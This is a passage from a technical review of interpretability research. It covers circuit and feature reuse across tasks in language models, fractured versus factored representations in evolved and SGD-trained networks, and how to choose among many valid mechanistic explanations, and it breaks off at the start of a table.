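Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found much more sharing between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert enjoyed themselves at school and must complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the other, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and must name the colour of one of them.

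The researchers traced both circuits backwards from the output by patching one attention head at a time. In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer attention away from the repeated name, and mover heads copy the remaining name into the answer. The colour circuit also starts by detecting a repetition, since the question repeats the word "pencil". Content gatherer heads then pass on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy its colour. The circuits share 25 heads, with four more only in the name circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the overlap is 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would overlap by about 4%.

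For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for naming capital cities and for choosing a later year. These circuits shared 17 to 25% of their components with the first two. The percentages use a different denominator, the size of the new circuit alone. As Jaccard indices, they would be roughly 7 to 10%.

Researchers intervened on the model to test whether the shared heads also did the same job across tasks. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always named one of the three colours on offer. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. The researchers forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. A negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing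 only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The researchers had to supply the wrong colours, so the higher accuracy does not show what the model could do unaided. The reaction of the untouched mover heads is better evidence. After the researchers changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. The researchers had predicted both effects from the name task.

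The overlap was smaller in larger versions of the model. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, four of the top ten name-task heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads in both tasks. Comparing only the most important parts can therefore miss a part that does the same job in two tasks but ranks high in only one.

### Symbols, word problems and code

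Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as Python code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. It might use different neurons for each format, or the same neurons with less success on some formats. To find out, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format. They selected candidates with attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, and then patched those candidates one by one.

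The sets of neurons kept for the three formats overlapped most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as the sets grew. Chance overlap would have risen with set size, so the pattern suggests a small shared core plus neurons that are more specific to each format. Removing the core reduced faithfulness quickly, while removing random sets of the same size had little effect.

The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the core neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. For multiplication, the method corrected 80 to 85% of failures. The copied activations come from a run that had already found the answer, so the experiment mainly shows that the rest of the model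 uses the core's output in the same way in each format. The original mistake may have arisen in earlier, format-specific parts of the model, which the experiment did not test.

Evidence that the neurons follow the same rules in each format is weaker. Naganna and colleagues assigned each shared neuron to one or more families of heuristics, such as "the result lies in a range". On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, although the overlap between the sets of families was 0.64. Even neurons with the same families may follow different rules, because a family is broader than a rule. A neuron that favoured results from 150 to 180 in one format and 300 to 330 in another would still count as a match.

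Reuse across formats can be high even if reuse across inputs is low, so these results are compatible with what Li and Subramani found when they built circuits from single neurons. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% when the parts were heads and whole MLPs. A bag of heuristics would reuse neurons more across formats than across inputs. The problems 226 − 68 and 31 − 14 need different range neurons, whereas 226 − 68 needs the same ones in digits and in words.

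Attention heads can also keep their role when the format changes. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts that contained little more than repeated letters. These heads influenced how the count of each letter affected the model's answer. Ablating them also lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on a task in ordinary English, where the model had to judge which of two claims was supported by more reports. Ablating random sets of heads lowered it by 0.8 points.

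### Calculation and grammar

Reuse seems to be much rarer between arithmetic and grammar. Kisako and colleagues extracted circuits for ten tasks in five language models, keeping the 2.5% of connections they estimated to be most important. The table gives the cross-task faithfulness of five of these circuits in Qwen3-8B. In the "first step" task, the model must name the part of an expression to calculate first, which is 2 * 5 in "6 + 2 * 5".

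| Circuit from | Run on: calculation in digits | Calculation in words | Spelling out an expression | First step | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| First step | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.13 |

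The two calculation circuits are almost interchangeable, and their structures overlap relatively heavily. They are useless for verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet are"), but the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on calculation, 40% of the calculation circuit's own score.

Structural overlap and faithfulness give different results for spelling out. The spelling-out circuit does not overlap especially heavily with the calculation circuit, but it scores 0.48 on calculation in digits, 80% of the score of that task's own circuit. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may matter greatly for several tasks, in which case counting connections gives them too little weight. They therefore warn that low overlap does not prove independence. The fixed size of the circuits may also contribute, since 2.5% of the connections may be more than spelling out requires. When the researchers instead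 used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits transferred less well.

The scores for the first-step task should be read with similar caution. Even the verb agreement circuit scores 0.31 on this task, more than half the 0.57 scored by the task's own circuit. But the test scored only the first token of the answer, the "2" in "2 * 5". Most of the grammar circuits did worse when scored on the whole expression.

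A model may use different circuits for tasks that people see as related. Finding the first step of a calculation and finding the innermost phrase of a sentence both require analyzing nested structure, yet neither circuit worked well on the other task. The first-step circuit was not much use for calculation either, although a person would have to decide on the order of operations before calculating. Kisako and colleagues think the models may not calculate step by step, and mention a bag of heuristics as one alternative.

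### One feature in sums, tables and citations

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses individual features. They trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate the original's MLPs. They then used it to draw attribution graphs, which show the features that influence a particular answer and the connections between them. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimates the size of the sum and another finds its last digit. The second path contains a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and this feature favours results ending in 5.

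The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in text that contains no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it is active just before the end time of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. In a list of references, it is active just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is evidence of reuse, because the feature has the same effect on the last digit as in an ordinary sum.

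They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so counting active features gives a higher estimate of reuse than counting influential ones. To test causation, they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the right language each time, although this required activations six times as strong as in the original prompt.

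Lindsey and colleagues measured how common multilingual features are by comparing the features active on paragraphs and on their translations, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the middle layers were often active in several languages, while those in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one. English still had a privileged role in the model's outputs. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations also form in models trained without a dominant language, so they do not depend on a surplus of English text.

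Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their examples come from that quarter. The examples show that a production model reuses some features widely, but they don't show what share of its features it reuses.

### Few rules and high reuse are separate criteria

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is an entry in a lookup table. It covers only two of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 6 with 9 and 9 with 6, but the model uses this narrow rule in sums, tables and citations. The networks of Csordás and colleagues instead had a general algorithm without reuse, with a separate adder for each pair of inputs. A network can therefore reuse many heuristics, or keep several copies of one general algorithm.

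The toy adder and the table from the earlier examples illustrate the difference. Each network in the table below adds numbers from 0 to 9 in three formats.

| Network | Breakable parts | Can it add 12 + 3? | Places to repair a wrong 6 + 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adder for all formats | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| An adder for each format | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| One table for all formats | 100 | No | 1 |
| A table for each format | 300 | No | 3 |

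In these networks, the kind of rule determines which numbers the network can handle, and reuse determines how many formats a repair fixes. Reuse also spreads errors, so a wrong entry for 6 + 9 in the shared table gives a wrong answer in all three formats, whereas with separate tables the network might still be right in two of them.

Reuse during training can, however, extend the range of inputs a part handles. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that computes both a × b and (c + d) × e. If a, b, c and d all lie between 0 and 9, a shared multiplier also receives numbers up to 18, the largest value of c + d. It can then handle larger values of a than the first task contained. Even a multiplier that only looked up products in a memorized table would benefit, because training would give it more entries.

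### When reuse goes too far

Suppose the shared adder must also add times on a 12-hour clock, where 11 + 3 is 2. If further training makes the adder wrap around at 12, ordinary sums will go wrong. It would be better to reuse the adder unchanged and do the wrapping in another part that is active only for times. Reuse is excessive when one part combines jobs that need to change independently. Csordás and colleagues similarly note that separate modules protect a network from interference, because changing the weights for one function does not affect the others.

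This criterion doesn't give an ideal value for the Jaccard index. Two formats of the same sum should share almost everything after the network has read the numbers, while calculation and verb agreement may need to share very little. Csordás and colleagues say that the right amount of sharing is unclear for many tasks, so they rely mainly on how removing weights affects performance. Overlap might still predict accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but showing this would take separate evidence.

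An index near 1 between unrelated tasks would be a warning sign, because nobody could then repair one task's circuit without changing the others. Li and Subramani found an index of 0.56 for heads and whole MLPs, which is hard to judge because an MLP contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks can depend on the same MLP but use different neurons within it. When they ablated circuits made of single neurons, they damaged the circuit's own task far more than other tasks. Much of the apparent sharing may therefore come from measuring it over such large components.

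## Networks with the same outputs and different internal structure

Studies of reuse compare the parts that one network uses for different tasks. Comparing two networks that do the same task, one of them known to be well organized, can help show whether training itself leads to poor structure. Kumar and colleagues found such pairs among networks that draw pictures, and used them to support their hypothesis that training towards one fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations (FER).

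Fracture is needless duplication, entanglement is unwanted interference, and a network can have either without the other. Suppose a network draws a face. If it has separate parts for the left and right eyes, the eyes are fractured, and enlarging both takes two changes. If the part that sets eye size also tints the background, the eyes and background are entangled, and changing one changes the other. The eyes are fractured but not entangled if each has its own part that affects nothing else, and entangled but not fractured if a single part draws both and also tints the background. The ideal is called a unified factored representation (UFR), where "unified" means free of fracture and "factored" means free of entanglement.

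### Two networks that draw the same skull

The networks in the experiment are compositional pattern-producing networks. Each one takes the position of one pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture of its output for every input in its domain. Researchers can also make a picture for each hidden unit, a unit between the input and the output, by colouring every pixel according to the unit's activation there. For example, a unit that computes a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate produces a picture with mirror symmetry.

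One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 pictures as parents. The site then randomly altered the networks that generated them, by changing weights or adding units and connections, and displayed the offspring. Visitors had no set goal and could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Its ancestors became mirror-symmetric between steps 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull.

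The evolved network has an irregular layout, with connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt it as a layered network, adding units that carry values unchanged through the skipped layers, so the computation stayed the same. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. They used SGD for 100,000 steps, with all 256 × 256 pixels at every step, and the resulting picture looks identical to the evolved network's.

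The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. The network contains only 24 distinct unit patterns, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the SGD network, the units form a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and the skull becomes symmetric only at the output layer.

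Irregular units do not prove that a network is fractured, because a shared mechanism could be spread across many of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorts the picture and usually breaks the symmetry. Networks for a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, whereas in the SGD version a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem. They chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and released the full set so that others can check the selection.

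They also considered whether the SGD network might be well organized along directions that combine several units. A principal component analysis of the skull network made its activations look slightly more orderly, but still nothing like those of the evolved network. Changing the weights along random directions, which does not depend on the choice of units, produced the same contrast between the two networks as changing one weight at a time. But all of these comparisons rely on visual judgement, and the experiment includes no numerical measure of fracture or entanglement that would work for a network whose activations do not form a picture.

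### What could explain the difference

Human selection is the most serious confounder. Picbreeder visitors chose among randomly altered networks, so a line of descent survived only if random alterations kept producing pictures that people liked. Changing a weight and looking at the result tests almost the same property. Picbreeder's selection process therefore indirectly rewarded success on this test, while SGD rewarded only a match with the target. Kumar and colleagues see this as part of the explanation, since they think open-ended search favours networks that are easy to adapt. They also say that SGD might produce much less FER if researchers used it differently. The comparison is good evidence that a well-organized solution exists and that ordinary SGD didn't find it, but weaker evidence that gradient descent can't find one.

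The evolved network also grew from a small one, which left little room for duplicate parts. But growth alone does not seem to be enough. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm, without human selection, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. When SGD started from random weights on the sparse evolved layout, it got stuck in all three attempts and never drew the skull. The comparison therefore had to use the denser layered version, in which SGD could adjust many connections that the evolved network leaves unused.

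These networks also differ from ordinary ones because their units use a mixture of sine waves, bell curves and other functions, which makes symmetry and repetition easy to produce. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks that contained only rectified linear units (ReLUs), a standard kind of unit that outputs zero for any negative input. The hidden units still showed skull shapes covered in irregular detail, which cancelled out in the final output. Unusual functions therefore do not explain the disorder in the SGD networks. They may still explain some of the order in the evolved networks, because there was no evolved ReLU network to compare them with.

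### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues infer that FER may be limiting large models' generalization, creativity and continual learning (learning new things over time without losing old ones). The skull example supports these three inferences to different degrees.

The argument about generalization is that a network with little data on a subject must apply principles it learned elsewhere, and that this works badly if it stores each principle as separate pieces tied to particular contexts. The skull experiment could not test this, because training covered every pixel and the two networks agree on all of them. A more direct test would withhold some pixels on one side of the face from training and check whether the network uses the other side to fill them in.

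The evidence that well-organized weights help creativity is better but indirect. Small changes to the evolved network's weights produce plausible new skulls, so it is a better starting point for making new pictures that way. A language model usually produces new text by responding to a new prompt, with its weights fixed, so the skull result doesn't show whether well-organized weights would make its responses more inventive.

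The experiment is most closely connected to continual learning, because learning changes the weights. If nearby weight settings preserve symmetry, it should be easier to build on that symmetry with further training. But SGD changes all the weights together, in a direction that reduces the loss, and Kumar and colleagues did not retrain either network on a new picture. Sheppard and colleagues cite later work by Lehman and Stanley as evidence that Picbreeder networks are suited to continual learning.

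Even if these effects occur in small networks, large language models might not have FER. The examples from such models are mostly about behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered nine in all three trials when asked to count 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but ten in all three when asked to count 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different procedures for different objects. They draw a similar conclusion about a 2025 version of GPT-4o, which could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed all three times to replace chosen words in a sentence. However, a model that used one adder for all objects would also miscount the birds if an earlier part of the model passed the adder the wrong numbers. Both explanations fit the answers, but activation patching could distinguish them.

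GPT-4 counts the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture may still be there, hidden by better coverage in the training data, just as the SGD skull network produces a perfect picture despite its disordered internal structure. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, even though wrong answers are taken as support for it. Only internal evidence can settle the question, and so far it is mixed. The bags of heuristics in arithmetic and Othello suggest fracture, but Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly reuses one feature across sums, tables and citations.

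There is also a theoretical reason to expect some FER. Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that training on observations puts little pressure on a network to form mechanisms that people can edit separately, but offers no experiments.

### An auxiliary network that rewards regular activations

If SGD misses good structure because its objective does not ask for it, changing the objective should help. Sheppard and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. They call it a unified factored organizer (UFO). It receives activations from the main network, which trains to minimize

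task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The main network can reduce that term by making its activations easier to compress. It gains nothing by simply shrinking them, because the researchers first rescale each unit's activations to the same average and spread. The autoencoder, in turn, trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones, and the pressure on the main network would fall.

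The method has two forms. The per-unit form compresses one unit's activations across all inputs. For the butterfly, this reduces a picture of 65,536 pixels to two numbers. The per-layer form compresses a whole layer's activations for one input.

Both forms produced butterfly networks with more symmetric hidden units than ordinary SGD did, although the ordinary network also had a few. Both reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random seed, and some runs did not fit the picture properly. Sheppard and colleagues show activation pictures for these networks but no tests in which they change the weights, so it is unclear whether a single weight now controls something meaningful. The per-unit network also had many redundant units. Kumar and colleagues count redundancy as a sign of fracture, and a penalty on irregular patterns does not discourage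 copies of a regular one. Gradient descent can therefore produce tidier units without human selection, but a UFR requires more than tidy units.

### A faster start on division, and what it costs

For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. In this arithmetic 1 / 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The researchers trained the transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and recorded when it first got at least 99% of the other half right. Transformers typically show grokking on this task, reaching that point long after they have fitted the training half.

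All the networks, with or without a UFO, were trained with the same weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks the weights. The median over eight seeds was 98,000 steps with weight decay alone and 8,000 with the fastest UFO, which compresses attention weights (the numbers that determine how much a head takes from each position).

This comparison leaves out the autoencoder's work. Sheppard and colleagues report no running times, but the sizes of the networks allow a rough estimate. The transformer has about 0.4 million weights and processes 512 problems of about six tokens per step, which takes about 3.7 billion multiplications, including the backward pass. The fastest UFO has 2.4 million weights but processes only 40 attention connections. With four or five passes, that adds 0.4 to 0.5 billion multiplications, or 10 to 13%. This reduces the saving only slightly, from about 12 times to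 about 11 times.

The same calculation gives a different result for some of the other versions. The last two columns of the table are estimates of this kind.

| What the UFO compresses | Median steps | Speed-up in steps | Speed-up with an untrained autoencoder | Extra arithmetic per step | Speed-up in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attention connection, across problems | 8,000 | 12.3 | None (1 of 8 runs succeeded) | 10–13% | 11 |
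| A layer's attention, for each problem | 13,000 | 7.5 | 3.0 | Under 1% | 7.5 |
| A layer's MLP units, for each problem | 31,000 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 14–18% | 2.7 |
| Each MLP unit, across problems | 48,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 260–330% | 0.5 |

Three of the four versions still take less arithmetic to reach 99% than weight decay alone. The fourth takes about twice as much, because its autoencoder has to process 1,024 units. Actual running times could differ from these estimates, which also leave out the trial and error of choosing the settings. The size of the saving also depends on the baseline. Sheppard and colleagues chose a weight decay that made the ordinary network succeed reliably at around 100,000 steps, but did not look for the fastest value. Without weight decay in either group, the fastest UFO reduced the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, but two of its eight runs never reached 99%.

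It is less certain that learned regularity speeds up training. In the per-layer versions, an autoencoder left at its random starting weights also sped up training, by a factor of 2.4 to 3.0, so some of the gain comes from forcing activations through any narrow channel. Training the autoencoder added to the gain, especially for attention. The held-out problems come from the same set as the training problems, and the ordinary network eventually solves them too. The experiment is evidence that pressure towards compressible activations can speed up learning, but it does not show whether the finished networks would differ on unfamiliar inputs or in how easily people could modify them.

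### Factored representations from ordinary training

The strongest evidence against the FER hypothesis comes from transformers trained in the ordinary way. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated training data from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, each process produced a symbol, and the researchers combined the five symbols into one of 432 possible tokens. The transformer learned to predict the next token from the tokens alone, with no indication that each one stood for five symbols.

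To predict well, the transformer must track the hidden state of every process. The relevant information about each process fits into three numbers with a fixed total, so two of them determine the third. Tracking the processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Both methods predict equally well when the processes are independent, so the task does not favour either.

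The transformers learned the separate method. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas the combined method would have needed 135. Information about different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Shai and colleagues got similar results with a network wide enough to hold all 242 dimensions, so a lack of space does not explain the outcome. They present the finding as a reason for representational optimism, Kumar and colleagues' name for the belief that good representations develop on their own as developers scale up data and computing power.

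The result depends on conditional independence, which means that each hidden process must evolve separately from the others once the token is known. The processes may still influence one another through the symbols they produce, and the transformers also factored a chain in which each process depended on those before it. Shai and colleagues then broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty links the estimates for all five processes, so tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still went down to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when the noise was low and later added dimensions when it was high. This suggests a bias towards factoring that further training can partly undo.

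Training a recurrent network's inner weights may affect its internal structure. In *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space (2026)*, a fully trained recurrent network kept its estimates of two hidden variables separate, while a network in which only the input and output weights were trained mixed them as observations accumulated.

These experiments bear more on entanglement than on fracture. They show that a transformer stores information about separate processes in separate places, but a network could do that and still use several redundant circuits to update each estimate. The data were also unusually favourable, because the five processes varied in many combinations and the token sequences therefore contained ample evidence of which were independent. A single picture of a skull contains no such evidence about the mouth, which never moves. Kumar and colleagues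 make a related point when they distinguish a UFR from maximal compression. They note that the most compact network for one skull might have no separate control for opening the mouth.

Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the data. Ordinary training can separate things that vary independently in its examples, while the Picbreeder networks also have controls for changes that the finished picture never shows. Mirror symmetry is harder to explain this way, because it was visible in the pixels and the network trained with SGD still drew the two halves separately. Language models train on data that are far more varied than one picture but much less orderly than the output of five synthetic processes. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that larger models also factor their representations, although they tested only small ones.

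## When a shorter explanation is a better one

The comparison of the two skull networks relied on looking at pictures, which most networks don't produce. The length of an explanation might serve instead, but only if there is a reason to prefer short explanations. The argument for preferring them has three premises:

1. Several different explanations fit the same network.
2. Fit alone cannot choose among them.
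3. Of two equally faithful explanations, the shorter is less likely to fit by accident and easier to use.

Researchers should therefore prefer the shorter of two explanations of the same network. To rank two different networks by the length of their explanations, researchers would also have to assume that they had found something close to the shortest explanation of each.

### Many explanations of one small network

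Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams whose explanations of the same network both seemed valid but contradicted each other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many explanations one network can have. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that still gave every right answer. For each of these circuits, they then counted the ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. There were 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

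They also went from algorithm to network, taking two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that matched the intermediate steps of each. To test a match, they replaced the units' activations with those from another input and made the corresponding change to the algorithm's step. They counted the match as perfect if the network and the algorithm always gave the same output after these changes. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

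Larger networks had more rival circuit readings. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had fewer spare units.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for large language models. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which suggests that the rival explanations are not merely different descriptions of a single mechanism.

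All of the XOR explanations have perfect scores, so the scores give no basis for choosing among them. An engineer who wants to repair the network still has to choose, because the explanations place the same step in different units, though someone who only wants to predict the network's answers may not need to.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

An explanation needs an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. For the toy adder, the map is trivial because the middle unit's activation is the sum. In larger networks, a step may correspond to a direction across many units, so researchers often train a map to find it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the map is not unique, even when the network and algorithm are fixed.

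If the map between a network and an algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect match is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with such maps and under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task. The inputs must be countable, and the network must have enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps. In each layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and some activations must lead to each possible answer. A sufficiently complex map can then identify the input from the activations and substitute activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires, so it is in effect the map, not the network, that carries out the algorithm.

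Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. With a complex map, the algorithm matched Pythia models in 100% of tests even when their weights were random. With a map limited to rotations, it came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task. The complex map failed on names that were missing from its own training data, so testing on new data offers some protection against misleading matches.

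Limiting the map's complexity is necessary, but even a linear map can pick out spurious features. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Yet a linear map can combine it with the direction that controls whether the verb is "is" or "are". Patching this combination from a sentence about a woman into one about a man could then change the verb, making it look as if the model made verbs agree with gender. The researchers found such spurious features in trained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

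One remedy for complex maps is to count the map as part of the explanation. "Read the middle unit" takes few bits, while a table that covers every pattern of activations takes an enormous number. Measures of fit don't include the map's length. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) concedes that its consistency score cannot exclude maps made complex enough to pass. The gender map is short, however, so counting bits would not expose it. Exposing it requires further interventions, such as changing the gender unit alone.

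### Why short explanations seldom fit by accident

There are fewer short explanations than long ones. Suppose a researcher tests explanations against the yes-or-no results of 100 ablations, and an explanation unrelated to the network predicts each result correctly half the time. Its chance of getting all 100 right is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. There are only 2²⁰, or about a million, explanations of 20 bits, so the chance that any of them fits by luck is at most 1 in 2⁸⁰. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ explanations of 100 bits, so on average one of them will fit by luck.

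This argument applies whether or not networks are simple, and it gives no reason to expect simple networks to generalize better. It assumes that the researcher chose the language for explanations before seeing the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that a method is more likely to find a spurious explanation when the set of possible explanations is larger and more complex. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

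*Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) compares two models of the cell cycle that reproduce a period of about 40 minutes. The detailed model has 11 free parameters and the smaller one has three. The detailed model can reach that period under far more combinations of synthesis and breakdown rates, so a good fit from the smaller model is more informative. But the smaller model has fewer free parameters because measurements had already fixed part of its behaviour, so its simplicity is based on evidence as well as a preference for simple models.

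The claim that shorter explanations are easier to use has less support. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls the preference for smaller circuits a common convention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests only that ascribing a simpler algorithm to a network may lead to better predictions, even if the algorithm is slightly inaccurate.

A preference for shorter explanations can also hide duplication when it should reveal it. Suppose a network has two adders, each of which can produce the sum alone. "The left adder computes the sum" is shorter than an account of both, and it fits every test in which the researcher keeps only the left adder. The same is true of the right adder when only that one is kept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions for it instead of simpler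 explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a suitable test called completeness, which requires that removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network have the same effect on both. Without the left adder, a circuit containing only that adder computes nothing, but the network still adds, so the short explanation fails the test.

### 1,000 bits against 10,000

The third premise applies only when explanations are equally faithful. The longer explanation is often more faithful, and a two-part code can weigh its extra length against its smaller error. In this example, the error is the number of bits that someone with the explanation would still need to reconstruct the network's answers.

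| Explanation | Length in bits | Remaining error in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| Long | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

The long explanation has the smaller total by 36,000 bits, because its 9,000 extra bits save 45,000 bits of error. This result depends on how much behaviour the explanation has to cover. If the errors come from 10,000 inputs, the short explanation leaves 5 bits of error per input and the long one leaves half a bit. For n inputs, the totals are 1,000 + 5n and 10,000 + 0.5n, so the short explanation is better when n is below 2,000. A researcher who studies one narrow behaviour may therefore be right to choose an explanation that would describe the whole network poorly.

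*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system that explains observations with short programs and trades length against error in a different way. It multiplies the error by a constant greater than 1 for each step in the program. If the constant were 1.1, an extra step would be worth adding only if it reduced the error by more than about 9%. Researchers have to choose that constant, whereas in a two-part code, one bit of explanation always counts the same as one bit of error. The paper also assumes that the shortest adequate program will contain the most reusable parts, which is close to what a test of the link between brevity and reuse would have to show.

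### Simplicity among the explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list explanatory virtues, properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They require any explanation of a network's mechanism to be testable and to trace a causal chain through real parts of the network. Among explanations that meet both requirements, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation succeeds on data that were not available when it was devised.

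An explanation is hard to vary if small edits only make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. With both terms in bits, this is the total from the two-part code with a minus sign: −51,000 for the short explanation above and −15,000 for the long one. Because the definition considers only small edits, the short explanation could still be hard to vary, if every small change to it made the total worse.

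Simplicity can be a reason to prefer one otherwise good explanation over another. A complete record of a network's computation is accurate, causal and testable, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider it a good explanation, because it compresses nothing.

They also value explanations that connect observations. An account with one shared adder implies that a fault in one format will appear in the others, whereas an account with separate adders does not. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, they measure the connection as

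log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ],

which is zero if E treats the observations as unrelated. Reuse in a network makes such explanations possible, because one statement about a shared part covers several tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that current methods neglect this virtue.

Their assessment of four methods is as follows.

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
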